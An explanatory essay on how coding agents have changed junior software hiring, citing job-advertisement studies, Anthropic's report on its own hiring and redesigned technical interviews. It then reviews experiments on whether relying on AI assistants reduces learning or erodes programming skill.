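Employers now ask for more experience in junior software jobs than they did before ChatGPT. Coding agents can pass many of the tests that used to show whether a beginner was any good, and most of the replacement tests still favour people who understand code. People who can't program build software at work, but usually as part of another job, and it is less clear that they earn more for it.

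### More experience for the same job title

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied nearly all US online job advertisements, using data from the company Lightcast. They found that after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers. For example, if senior vacancies had dropped from 1,000 to 800, a relative fall of 15% would have taken junior vacancies from 1,000 to 680.

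The relative fall was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering, so employers had not turned against junior engineers of every kind. But software developers can work from home much more easily than mechanical engineers, so the comparison doesn't rule out Lambert and Schindler's argument that remote work is what hurt juniors.

Experience requirements also rose. Westby and colleagues found that most of the rise came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, rather than from a shift toward more demanding jobs. Someone who would have qualified for a title in 2022 might not qualify for it today. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers' work, one participant complained that employers expect even interns to have years of experience, and asked how anyone was supposed to get it.

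AI may not be the only reason employers ask for more experience. When hiring is weak, more people apply for each job, so employers know they can ask for more and get it.

In the junior vacancies that remained, employers put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI-specific skills. This is discouraging for vibe coders who hope their skill with AI will get them a junior developer job. It isn't conclusive, since "attention to detail" is easy to ask for and appears in all sorts of job advertisements.

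Some employers have dropped other requirements. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 11 million British job postings from 2018 to 2024, in which demand for AI roles grew by 21% while degree requirements for those roles fell by 15%. This may not help vibe coders without degrees, because many AI roles involve building or training models, which takes a lot of programming. In South Korea, leading technology companies have stopped recruiting new software engineers in yearly cohorts and now hire experienced people as they need them.

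### What Anthropic now looks for

Anthropic has changed its hiring more than most companies have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the company's own records, that between early 2025 and mid-2026 the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

These are shares of a fast-growing workforce. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Even if the company only tripled over the whole period, its junior technical staff grew by a factor of about 3 × (56/61) × (14/21), or 1.8. So The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, goes too far. But many of these juniors may have joined before hiring them became a lower priority.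 Anthropic's advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, and its engineering and research teams had lowered the priority of junior hiring by April 2026.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the magazine Reason that the company is hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder explains that an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run her experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. This resembles Willison's view that agents amplify experience. It also helps explain why Anthropic might want fewer juniors, who often ran experiments that someone else had thought of.

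In an April 2026 survey, most Anthropic managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation.

A study used an automatic classifier to record which abilities interviewers mentioned in their notes on several thousand people hired since 2024. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs, and from about 7% to 28% for non-technical ones. Autonomy and judgment also came up more often for technical jobs, and domain expertise less often.

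Anthropic may still care whether its engineers can program. The notes cover only people it hired, so they can't show how those people differed from the ones it rejected. If nearly everyone who reaches an interview can program well, interviewers have little reason to mention it.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and the accidents it causes, doubts that interviewers assess judgment directly. He thinks they probably try to infer it from the usual coding and system-design interviews (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). If he is right, a vibe coder with excellent judgment would have trouble showing it, because she would first have to pass a coding interview.

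Judgment may matter so much because agents produce more than their users can read. The study also found that, at a normal reading speed, it would take 424 hours to read everything that the agents of a typical employee in engineering and research produce in a week, which has only 168 hours. Even Anthropic's engineers therefore have to decide which parts to read. A skilled programmer can do this partly by knowing where code tends to go wrong.

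Hochstein learned that Anthropic has 17 engineers for every product manager, and that this ratio has been rising. This also gives little support to the idea that companies now mainly need people to decide what to build.

### Should we believe Anthropic about its own hiring?

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises criticisms of Anthropic's motives and explanation that several outside researchers made to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic's report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and pointed out that no independent auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it shortsighted to hand development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

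Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University has found that job markets exposed to AI got worse before ChatGPT's launch, and he warned that bosses sometimes say AI caused cuts they would have made anyway. He was talking about the wider job market, but his objection applies here too.

The explanation deserves more suspicion than the hiring figures. Anthropic has an obvious interest in persuading investors that Claude can replace paid labour, but making up the figures when it is about to sell shares would be a large legal risk. Anthropic also became much richer and better known during this period, so experienced engineers who would once have ignored it probably started applying, which alone could have reduced the junior share.

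If so, it should also have attracted more experienced lawyers and salespeople. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the junior share barely changed in non-technical departments, where juniors still make up about a quarter of both hires and staff. This makes it more likely that AI was at least part of the reason. But outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic published only totals and charts.

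Anthropic's experience is harder to generalize to other employers. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that it could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Anthropic's employees can use new Claude models before the public, and most of its technical work is the kind that coding agents do best. It can also fill vacancies with experienced people from other companies. A regional insurer with old software and modest salaries can't easily do that, and employers can't all do it at once.

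### The test that Claude kept passing

Tristan Hume helps lead the Anthropic team that makes programs run faster on the chips that train its models. His *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a hiring test that he has had to redesign each time Claude caught up with it.

Applicants originally had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. More than 1,000 people completed the test. It was especially useful for judging people with little track record, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees.

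By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole problem to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the test's new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours.

This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour. A vibe coder could then have passed the test by pasting the instructions into the model. Like most people who take the test, the model concluded that the chip's memory would not allow anything faster, and it stopped. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it had matched the best human score.

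Hume didn't want to ban AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and his engineers use AI at work. He also decided against asking applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin, because people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem and might do best to watch Claude work. He tried a harder problem based on his own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers have struggled with similar problems and Claude had learned from their solutions.

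A set of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games finally proved too hard for Opus 4.5. Applicants have to write very short programs using a tiny, unusual set of instructions. They get no debugging tools, so they must decide whether to build their own or ask an AI to build them. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work.

A vibe coder who relied on Opus 4.5 would have failed. Someone who had never had a programming job but loved this sort of puzzle might have done well, but only by doing the programming herself. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so Claude may now do well on these puzzles too.

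The new test also resembles the job less than the old one did. Hume says his engineers now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, checking that they work correctly, and simplifying Claude's code. Each of these is hard to test fairly in two hours.

Other employers have had the same trouble. Elicit, which makes AI software for researchers, describes in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* a new take-home test that Opus 4.5 more or less solved at the first attempt. The company has also met candidates who seemed to be reading out an AI's answers during interviews.

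### Interviews without a coding test

Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) writes that small coding problems used to be a weak but useful guide to how well someone would do on his teams, but no longer are, because Claude is better at them and his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how they do on such tests. He was speaking only for his own team, although many people reported it as a company-wide decision.

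Rieseberg thinks this could be good for juniors. When software was expensive to build, a new employee had to spend years earning trust before anyone would risk money on her idea. Now she can build a working prototype over a weekend and show it to the people in charge. She may also question things her colleagues take for granted. When Rieseberg joined Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, people there believed the chief executive would never accept an offline version. He asked, and the chief executive was willing.

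He says he has seen fairly new engineers overtake people who are probably better coders. But Anthropic had already hired these engineers, presumably after they passed its coding interviews, so even the weaker coders among them are likely to be good programmers by most standards. His experience suggests that once someone programs well enough, getting even better may add little, but it doesn't show that an employee can do without programming skill. His advice about prototypes only helps people who already have a job where they can build them.

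Other companies have kept a technical interview but let candidates use AI. Laurie Voss, a web developer who writes about the industry, lists several examples in *A proposal* (2026). In 2025 Canva, which makes design software, replaced its interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI. Meta has made the same change to one of its two on-site coding interviews. Google is trying out AI-assisted interviews and others that test whether candidates understand code.

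A vibe coder could do well in an AI-assisted interview if the interviewer looked only at the finished program, but she would struggle if asked why it worked or what would happen if a line changed. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, questions like these distinguished the stronger programmers even though the finished games did not. A vibe coder applying to Meta would also have to pass the other coding interview. Elicit says that being able to review AI-written code is increasingly important, and that it is easy to tell when a candidate can't.

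### Voss's simulated customer

Voss proposes a test that would suit a vibe coder better. Each candidate would get one AI model playing a customer and another to build software with. The interviewer would watch both how the candidate finds out what the customer needs and what she decides to build.

Suppose the simulated customer is a salon owner who asks for a booking form. A weak candidate would build exactly what he describes. A better one might ask whether some appointments take longer than others, or discover that his real problem is customers who don't turn up. Someone who had worked in a salon might do this better than a computer science graduate.

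Voss also wants to know whether candidates can keep a whole system in mind and notice problems with it. That is harder for someone who doesn't know what a database is, but a vibe coder might learn enough about how systems fit together to do this without being able to write the code.

Voss wants every candidate to have the same interview, and cites 2022 research on how well interviews predict job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, so they account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. But those figures are for structured interviews in general, and Voss's version is still only an idea. An AI customer might also tell one candidate more than another, which would make the interviews less uniform.

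Voss is sceptical of employers who say they are hiring for "hunger" or "taste", since nobody seems to know what those words mean, and suspects that "hunger" is often code for youth. Some companies use internships to find out who is good. Shopify has expanded its programme from about 100 interns a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 for 2026. Over several months, a vibe coder could not easily hide her weaknesses, but she would have time to show her strengths. Small companies can rarely afford to test people this way, though.

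Voss believes junior hiring collapsed largely because employers can't tell which juniors will be good at the new kind of work. This can't explain how the decline began, because Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms adopting AI started falling in early 2023, and Hume's first test still identified good engineers a year later. But the lack of a reliable test could well be prolonging the decline, because an employer who can't judge a beginner's ability has more reason to insist on experience.

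### Building software in another job

A vibe coder who can't get a software job may still build software in the job she has. Voss argues in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* that this is already happening on a large scale, and that labour statistics miss it because they count workers by job title.

Vercel and Lovable, which both sell tools for building software with AI, say that most vibe coders are not developers. Vercel's figure is 63% of all people who vibe code, and Lovable's is 60% of its own users. Both companies benefit from making their products sound easy, and someone who isn't a developer by profession may still know how to program. But even if the true share of people who can't program is half as large, that would still be many people, since Lovable's users start more than 100,000 projects a day.

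Among the jobs that the statistics do cover, Voss also notes that the number of "computer programmers" in the US fell by 16% in the year to May 2025, while the number of software developers rose by 2%. The government counts programmers, who mostly write code to other people's specifications, separately from developers, who have a broader job. This would be expected if agents mainly replace people who only turn specifications into code, but some employers may just have changed their programmers' job titles.

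*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's non-technical employees each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. One salesperson built a dashboard that connected several work tools in three or four hours. The salesperson said this would previously have been far beyond their ability, according to *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article about the study.

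These employees have free access to some of the best models and can ask an engineer for help, so they probably build more than non-programmers elsewhere. But one participant in *Verification-Conditioned Use* described a product manager at another company who used an AI agent to carry out operations that once required a developer.

Non-technical employees who can build their own software may slightly reduce the need for programmers. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives two reasons why technical staff make up a smaller share of its workforce: non-technical employees can build their own software, and growing companies normally need more people in departments such as sales and finance. Anthropic does not separate the two effects.

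### Selling vibe-coded software

An employer who advertises for "vibe coding" may want an experienced engineer who works quickly with agents. A candidate can find out by asking whether the job includes reviewing or repairing the code.

Freelance work avoids the interview, since a customer can try the software and pay if she likes it. But a freelance vibe coder's customers could also build the software themselves. Suppose the hairdresser could build the booking form in six hours and values her time at $40 an hour. She has no reason to pay a freelancer more than about $240 for a form no better than her own. As agents improve, she might need only two hours, and the most she would pay would fall to $80. A skilled programmer can charge more if the hairdresser understands that she is also paying for someone to check that her customers' data is safe.

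A vibe coder who starts a company has to persuade customers to use her product, but she doesn't need an employer to hire her. Moltbook's founder got a job at Meta, but few founders are that lucky, and competition is growing. Voss reports that submissions of new apps to Apple's App Store rose by 24% in 2025, after falling for eight years, and were 80% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Demand for new apps doesn't seem to be growing with supply, since Demirer and colleagues found no rise in their total use. If there are 80% more new apps and total use is unchanged, the average new app gets 44% less use. This is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different sets of apps, but a founder should not assume that an app will find users just because it was cheap to build.

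### Does being able to build software raise pay?

Some evidence suggests that employers will pay more for AI skills outside software. In *What Anthropic's in-house philosopher says about the future of work*, Anderson (2026), who works at Indeed, writes that many Australian employers offer a significant wage premium to people who are good with AI, based on job advertisements on the site. But this premium covers all AI skills, and vibe coding may be a small part of them. These jobs may also pay more for other reasons, such as being at larger companies or requiring more experience.

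Similarly, by 2026 interviewers at Anthropic mentioned skill with AI tools in their notes nearly twice as often for non-technical hires as for technical ones. This may be because every engineer who applies can use an agent, while a lawyer or recruiter who can build her own tools still stands out. If so, the advantage will shrink as more lawyers and recruiters learn to build theirs.

A worker can also earn more by getting more done. One Anthropic employee told the researchers that automation had freed enough time for 30% more customer meetings. Someone paid on commission might earn more from those meetings, at least until her employer raises sales targets. People on a fixed salary have to ask for a rise or find a better job. Wilmers and colleagues recommend that employers give workers shares so that they benefit when AI makes the company more productive, which suggests they don't expect ordinary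 wages to pass on those gains.

Building a tool can even weaken its maker's position. If an accountant automates her invoice matching, her employer can keep using the tool after she leaves. Her position is stronger if the rules keep changing and she is the one who knows how the tool should change with them.

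## Does heavy AI assistance weaken programming skill?

A skilled programmer's advantage over a vibe coder depends on what she can do without AI. If directing agents all day weakens those abilities, she may slowly lose that advantage. And if beginners who rely on agents never acquire those abilities, there will be fewer skilled programmers to replace her.

Several experiments show that people can learn less when AI does the work for them, but hardly anyone has tested whether experienced programmers get worse. People often lump both worries together as "deskilling".

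### Skill held and skill being formed

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still acquiring it. The same person can do both. An engineer who has written Python for 15 years is applying a skill when she has an agent write a Python script. When she has it write her first Rust program, she also misses a chance to learn Rust.

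Fan uses K₀ for what a person can do without AI at the start, and K₁ for what she can do without it after a period of use. The difference, K₁ − K₀, is what she has learned. Measuring it requires two tests without AI, one before that period and one after, preferably after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The quality of her work with AI is a poor guide to how much she has learned, because she can produce excellent work without getting any better at it herself.

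AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, but no tests of what those workers can do without AI. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions could show whether a lawyer got her script working, but not whether she could write more of it herself in April than in October. Experiments test people without AI, but they involve at most about a thousand people, usually students. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap and concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across the population.

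### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a reply from a website. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

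The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The others could only search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

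The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference, and summaries differ on what that means. Michels and colleagues read it as 17 percentage points, which matches the averages of 50% and 67% in Anthropic's text. But the gap was probably about 15 percentage points, because 4.15 is about 15% of 27 and Anthropic's own chart shows averages of about 50% and 65%. The 17% figure doesn't fit as a relative drop either, since the AI group scored nearly a quarter below the control group.

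The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second, so the time limit may have hidden some of AI's benefit.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. A typical Trio error is calling a function without telling the program to wait for it. Python prints a warning, and someone who works out what it means learns one of the things the quiz tested.

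### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
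| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%, so they account for essentially all of the AI group's deficit. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask questions, so these scores don't show that people who ask for explanations lose nothing by using AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

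The trial casts doubt on typing out the assistant's code by hand as a remedy. The nine people who did this took longer than the nine who pasted the code, and scored no better.

Shen and Tamkin studied programmers using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. They expect an agent to reduce learning more because it requires even less work from the user, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They gave the quiz minutes after the task, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later. The programmers also had little reason to study the library, because they had been told to work as fast as possible and most of them would never need it again.

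The results are discouraging for someone who hopes to become a programmer by vibe coding. Everyone in the trial could already program, yet those who had the assistant write everything could answer only 39% of the questions about what they had just built. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study of consultants without technical backgrounds who used AI for data science. The AI let the consultants do much more, but they lost their new abilities when they lost access to it, and the researchers compared it to an exoskeleton.

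### Can faster work make up for learning less?

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks it is obvious that people learn less from a task when AI does it. But he argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that they may still learn more in total, because they get through more tasks. A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more of them.

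In the Trio trial, the four people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 25 for the group without AI. At that rate, they could have done 28% more tasks in the same time. But their quiz scores were 40% lower, so doing more tasks would probably not have made up for learning less from each one. Modern agents save far more time than that on large jobs, which supports Goedecke's argument, but programmers may spend the time saved directing more agents and learn little from any of them.

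Goedecke suspects that nothing really substitutes for working through code by hand, though he thinks engineers who ship twice as many changes will at least see more parts of the system. He also points out that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who turns down a much faster method to learn more is doing her job worse, at least in the short run.

### What happens to students

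The Trio trial lasted about an hour. Fan describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI.

Bastani and colleagues gave another group a version of the same model that they had instructed to offer hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better during practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who never had AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm. But the gain during practice didn't lead to a similar gain on the exam, so even a well-designed tutor can make students look much more skilled than they are.

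Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Fan cites, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those with earlier access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The gains came mostly from people who asked for explanations. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI lowered people's later performance without it, mostly among those who asked for solutions. As in the Trio trial, participants chose what to ask for.

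*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 students. On average, students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, which is not clearly different from zero. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

That average combines two kinds of exam. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 higher, though this comes from only three studies. When nobody could use AI, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 lower, which is no clear difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher.

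This is much less alarming than the Trio result, where the AI group scored about 0.74 standard deviations lower. One likely reason is that students in a course have teachers, exercises and an upcoming exam, so a student who lets AI do her homework can still learn the material later. Many of the studies also lack records of how much students used AI, and their results varied so much that an average near zero could hide harm in some classrooms and benefit in others.

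Maier and colleagues also combined 14 studies of productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments but close to zero in open-source projects. Their search ended in December 2025, so these studies mostly involved older tools. Almost all the learning studies used OpenAI's chatbots, so they can't show how having a coding agent from the first week affects a student.

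### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise on programming puzzles and compete in contests for a chess-style rating.

Yao couldn't see who used AI and had to infer it from how people practised. People who write their own code often submit it, see that it fails, and try again within minutes. An AI's solution is more likely to succeed the first time, and if it fails, the person who submitted it may not know what to change. Yao therefore treated more first-time successes, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries as signs of AI use.

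The main comparison covers 6,690 people who were still practising after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 1,407 had competed in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, two major supervised programming competitions that prohibit AI and require contestants to qualify. The other 5,283 had not passed any such screening.

Among the unscreened users, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. The average gain was 300 rating points, and each standard deviation increase in apparent AI use was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller. That gap was about six times as large for people who started competing after GitHub Copilot appeared as for those who started before 2019. Among the screened users, there was no clear relationship between apparent AI use and improvement.

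Yao also found that, among recent entrants in the collegiate finals, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems. This finding is based on 80 results from 67 people, and teammates share a score.

Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them, while others use it to practise better. Both groups remain on Codeforces, but the qualifying rounds remove people who can't perform without AI. This explanation fits the experiments, but the study doesn't show that AI caused any of it, because people weren't randomly assigned to use AI and those who used it may have differed in motivation or free time.

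The pattern may not measure AI use, since a careful person who tests her code before submitting it would produce the same pattern. Users who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot, practised much like later users at the same stage of their careers. The difference between the newest and oldest users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where the AI of the time should have helped most.

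The ratings are also suspect, because nobody supervises Codeforces contests and some people may use AI in them. The contrast between screened and unscreened users depends on who is included. When Yao included people who had practised less, the screened users with the AI-like pattern also improved less. Even if the estimate is accurate, 18 points out of 300 is a small loss.

### Do experienced programmers lose their skill?

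None of the studies so far measured a loss of existing skill. Yao uses "erosion" to mean slower improvement. The Trio trial included many experienced programmers, and they too scored lower with AI, but only on a library they had never seen.

The evidence does not establish that AI tools degrade the abilities of experienced software engineers. The subheading of a Nature article, reprinted by Scientific American, goes further and states that the tools degrade the abilities of physicians and software engineers (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the software evidence as limited to industry usage data and self-reports. Maier and colleagues list the deskilling of experienced developers among the questions that still need long-term studies.

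Personal reports of weakening skills are easy to find. Jarett Malouf, a software engineer, asks how he can manage work that he is forgetting how to do himself (Malouf, 2026, *Stack Underflow*). Jacob Rockowitz, who builds websites with Drupal, writes that his coding and problem-solving skills have weakened from lack of use (Rockowitz, in *Vibing Drupal*). *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) found similar complaints about the whole profession in developers' online discussions.

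These people may well be right about themselves, but programmers' impressions of how AI affects them are not very reliable. The developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Programmers also can't easily tell whether they have lost a skill or are only rusty. Someone who hasn't written a loop by hand for a year might need ten minutes to get it back, or might find that she can no longer plan a program at all, which would matter much more for her career.

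*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) measured the behaviour of 669 developers before and after they began using agents, and compared them with 228 developers on projects without agents. Those who adopted agents put as much effort into coding as before and did somewhat more testing. Their descriptions of proposed changes became 77% longer, though agents may have written many of them. Their reviews of other people's code became quicker and less thorough, but so did reviews on projects without agents.

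Awan found no sign that agents made developers lazy, but a developer can keep up her output and testing while losing the ability to do either without AI. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, randomly give some of them agents for a year, and then test everyone again without AI. That would now be hard to arrange. Some developers declined to join METR's second trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI.

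### Endoscopists, pilots and patent lawyers

The most cited evidence that professionals lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at several centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterward.

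*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out the objections. The study included only 19 endoscopists, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect in other fields, but it doesn't establish the effect even in endoscopy.

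The doctors might also have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes skill decay, where a person loses an ability through disuse, from complacency, where she pays less attention because a machine usually catches the problem. Either could explain why a programmer misses a fault in an agent's code. A complacent programmer may do better as soon as she knows that nobody else is checking, while one whose skill has decayed needs practice.

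That research builds on studies of airline pilots, who have used autopilots for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots who had recently flown more by hand tended to handle the aircraft better.

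If programmers are like these pilots, they will still be able to write a loop but will lose the habit of keeping a whole program in mind. Losing that habit would be worse than forgetting how to write a loop, because an agent can write the loop. But the comparison is loose, partly because airlines require pilots to pass regular simulator checks, while many programmers never take another test of unaided skill after they are hired. Also, a pilot using autopilot mostly monitors a flight that goes as planned, whereas a programmer directing agents still has to make many decisions.

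Two other studies are more encouraging. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which some practising patent lawyers used AI to help with drafting. When everyone later did a task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. In the other study, call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

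Those workers had apparently learned from AI's suggestions. The patent experiment is also better designed than the endoscopy study, because it had a randomised comparison group. But three months is short, and a lawyer revising an AI's draft still works closely with the text, whereas an engineer who lets 64 agents run overnight may see very little of what they write.

### Is programming by hand like assembly language?

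Goedecke's point about what employers pay for suggests a stronger reply, that the lost skill may not matter. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which specifies the processor's individual instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions from languages such as Rust. Most programmers can't write assembly, and few employers care. If agents take over writing Rust in the same way, forgetting how to write it won't make a programmer less employable.

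The comparison works for some skills, but a compiler's task is easier than an agent's. A Rust program has an exact meaning, which the compiler has to preserve, and if the program breaks the language's rules, the compiler stops and reports an error. A request in English usually leaves a lot out, and the agent has to infer the rest. The hairdresser, for example, never said that two customers must not get the same slot. If the agent leaves that rule out, a person has to notice the mistake.

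So we should ask which skills a person still needs to direct and check an agent. Shen and Tamkin divide programming into writing, reading, and debugging code, and understanding the concepts behind it.

Writing code is the easiest programming skill to give up. An agent can produce the correct syntax, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily fix a syntax error. The main drawback of forgetting how to write code may be failing a hiring test that doesn't allow AI.

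A person needs to be able to **read code** to check the riskiest parts of what an agent has written. She can practise this while using agents, provided she actually reads their code. The Trio results are mildly reassuring, since AI made the least difference on the questions about reading code.

Debugging skill matters most when an agent keeps failing to fix a bug, because that is when an employer is most likely to need a person. It may also be the skill most at risk from using agents. An agent runs the tests, finds an error and fixes it, often before anyone notices it. The programmer is left with only the hardest bugs and has had no practice on easier ones.

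Understanding programming concepts seems to remain valuable even as writing code by hand becomes less so. The people who built Moltbook could have protected their users without writing any code if they had known that a public database key needs access rules. In the Zurich experiment, students who knew more computer science got better results from an AI even though they never saw its code. But many people learn these concepts by writing programs and seeing them fail, and nobody knows how well they would learn them otherwise.

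A skill is not necessary just because programmers have always had it. Agents also review and debug code, and they did most of the checking in the security audits by Deng and colleagues. But Vella and Blincoe found that engineers who use AI spend part of their time evaluating and correcting its work. As long as employers pay engineers to do this, they have a reason to care whether the engineers still can.

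Even a programmer who keeps her general skill may stop knowing her own employer's software. She has to learn each new part of the system, and if agents write those parts, she may never do so. She would still be better than a vibe coder at working out what the code does. But she would be somewhat easier to replace, because a good programmer hired from outside would understand the new parts about as well as she does.

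### How to use AI and still learn

The experiments suggest that people learn more when they ask AI for explanations or feedback on their own attempts than when they ask it for answers. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised comforting someone in distress, and an AI assessed their replies and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. Although the trial didn't involve programming, a beginner could use an agent similarly by writing a function herself and asking what is wrong with it.

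Making things harder for students doesn't always help them. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who were told by an AI what to change were far more likely to revise their work than those who were only prompted to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflective questions. If a student has never heard of Row Level Security, she won't discover it just because an agent asks whether she has thought about safety.

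Some products now have settings for learners, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code. Fan warns that choosing the right setting isn't enough, because people can passively use a tool that gives hints or thoughtfully use one that gives answers. In the Trio trial, two people had the assistant write everything and still got the highest scores, because they then questioned it about the code.

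Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about the field, suggests that beginners who use agents form a hypothesis before prompting, ask why often, read the changes, predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Skill Decay*). This routine seems sensible, though nobody appears to have tested it. Predicting what will fail is particularly easy to practice, since it takes a minute and the agent's tests will show whether the prediction was right.

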